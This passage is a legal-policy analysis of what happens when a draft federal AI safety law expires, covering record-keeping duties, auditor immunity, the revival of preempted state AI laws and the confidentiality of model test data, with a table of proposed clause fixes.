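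The draft requires developers and auditors to keep each audit report and its supporting material for five years. Papers from an audit completed in March 2028 should therefore be kept until March 2033, but the duty to keep them would expire in December 2029. Section 109 would not extend that duty, because a duty to keep papers in the future is not a liability that anyone has already incurred.

The government generally has five years to sue for a civil penalty, so it could bring this case as late as November 2034. A developer that expected a lawsuit could not lawfully destroy the evidence, and the government could demand documents through the court. But an auditor that knew nothing of a dispute could innocently discard its files, and that risk would grow the longer the attorney general waited.

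### Does an auditor's immunity outlast the law?

The draft protects licensed auditors from lawsuits if a model they audited causes a catastrophe. Suppose an auditor approves a developer's safeguards in June 2029, the model helps someone carry out a deadly attack in March 2030, and the victims' families sue the auditor under state law.

The immunity depends on whether the auditor was licensed at the time of the audit, which suggests that the drafters meant it to cover later harm. But the immunity is in the audit section, all of which would have expired three months before the attack. Section 109 preserves liabilities, and an immunity is the opposite of a liability. The families could argue that no federal law protected the auditor when the attack happened, and that the auditor had always known the end date.

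An old English case, *Steavenson v. Oliver* (1841), gives the auditor some support. A temporary law had allowed army and navy surgeons to practice as apothecaries without the usual examination, and the court held that surgeons who had gained this right kept it after the law expired. An American court would not have to follow that case, but its reasoning is sensible, and the draft's wording about the time of the audit gives the auditor the better argument. That argument is not strong enough to make insurance cheap, though. Audits closest to the end date would carry the most risk, and some firms might refuse them.

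The draft also has an exception to the immunity, which lets victims sue over death or serious physical injury if they can show by clear and convincing evidence that the auditor's willful misconduct caused it. A court should keep both the immunity and the exception or neither, because if only the immunity survived, an auditor who had deliberately hidden a danger would be better protected after the law ended than before.

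The US House text of the FRONTIER Act has nearly the same immunity but no end date, so the question would arise only if Congress repealed it.

### Do displaced state laws apply again?

Preemption stops a state from enforcing its law but leaves the law on the books. The closest precedent comes from bankruptcy law. Congress passed a national bankruptcy act in 1867 and repealed it in 1878. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that the federal act had only suspended Louisiana's insolvency law, which took effect again after the repeal.

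State AI laws would therefore probably apply again on December 7, 2029, without a new vote. The Office of Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause. The June draft would block at least the parts of such laws that regulate how companies develop a model before release. Developers would have to comply with those parts again the day the federal rules ended, and the state offices that enforce them might be understaffed after three idle years.

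A law that a state passed during those three years is a harder case, because the draft forbids states to "establish" laws on model development as well as to enforce them. A court might hold that a law passed in 2028 was void from the start and that the state had to pass it again, or it might treat the law as suspended, like one passed before the preemption began. A cautious legislature could avoid the problem by passing its law after the preemption ended, but that would leave a gap with neither federal nor state rules.

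It is also unclear whether a state could punish a developer in 2030 for something it did in 2028. The developer would have a good defense, since the state could not lawfully apply its rules in 2028. The draft does not address this question, but adding a sentence would settle it.

### What happens to confidential test data?

The draft has two protections for information that companies share with the center. First, the center may not publish it without the company's consent, and a public records request cannot force its release. Second, no federal, state, local or tribal government may use it to regulate the company's activity. Both protections are in the section that "shall terminate".

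Other laws would cover much of the first kind. Public records law has a lasting exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information, and a federal official who leaks a trade secret can face criminal charges. The 2003 ruling that protected export data under an expired act would help the department less, because no presidential order would keep the center's rules in force.

The limit on using the data to regulate has no obvious substitute. Suppose a developer volunteers a model for testing in 2028, and the center finds it is good at breaking into computer networks. While the law lasts, no government can use that result to restrict the developer. In 2030, after the law has expired, another federal agency might try to, and so might a state if it obtained the report.

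Some people would welcome that, because a regulator that knows a model is dangerous should be able to act on it. But the developer would have shared the model on the understanding that nobody could use the results that way. If the protection disappeared with the center, developers might hold back their most sensitive models in its last year, and a successor that depended on voluntary testing would find it harder to win their trust.

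Deleting the files when the mandate ends would protect the secrets but might destroy evidence the attorney general needs. Another office could keep the files sealed and release them only to a court or to a successor agency bound by the same limits.

### What a complete expiry clause needs

The draft's end dates take up a sentence each. A fuller clause would deal with the problems above one by one.

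| Problem | What the clause could provide |
|---|---|
| Penalties survive, but the duty to keep evidence ends | Record-keeping duties last until the time for suing has run out |
| States must notify a director who no longer exists | A named official takes over the director's part in lawsuits |
| Independent counsels could decide for themselves when to stop | A fixed wind-down period for tests and audits already under way |
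| Nobody can be a de facto officer in an office that has ended | Protection for people who relied in good faith on a license issued just after the end date |
| An auditor may lose immunity for work done under a license | Immunity and its exception both cover every audit done before the end date |
| State laws may return overnight | A set date for their return, with no penalties for conduct while federal law displaced them |
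| Limits on the use of test data end with the center | The limits continue, and a named office keeps the files |
| A savings clause may seem to expire with the rest of the law | These rules go in a section that has no end date |

Congress could rely on section 109 to preserve existing penalties, but it would be safer to preserve them explicitly, along with the right of state attorneys general to sue.

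Audits, records and limits on test data would need different wind-down periods. If an audit takes three months, six months would be enough to finish one that began on the last day of the mandate and to hand over the results. The records would have to last at least five years. The limits on test data might need to last longer, because a method of getting around a model's safeguards could remain dangerous for as long as anyone used the model.
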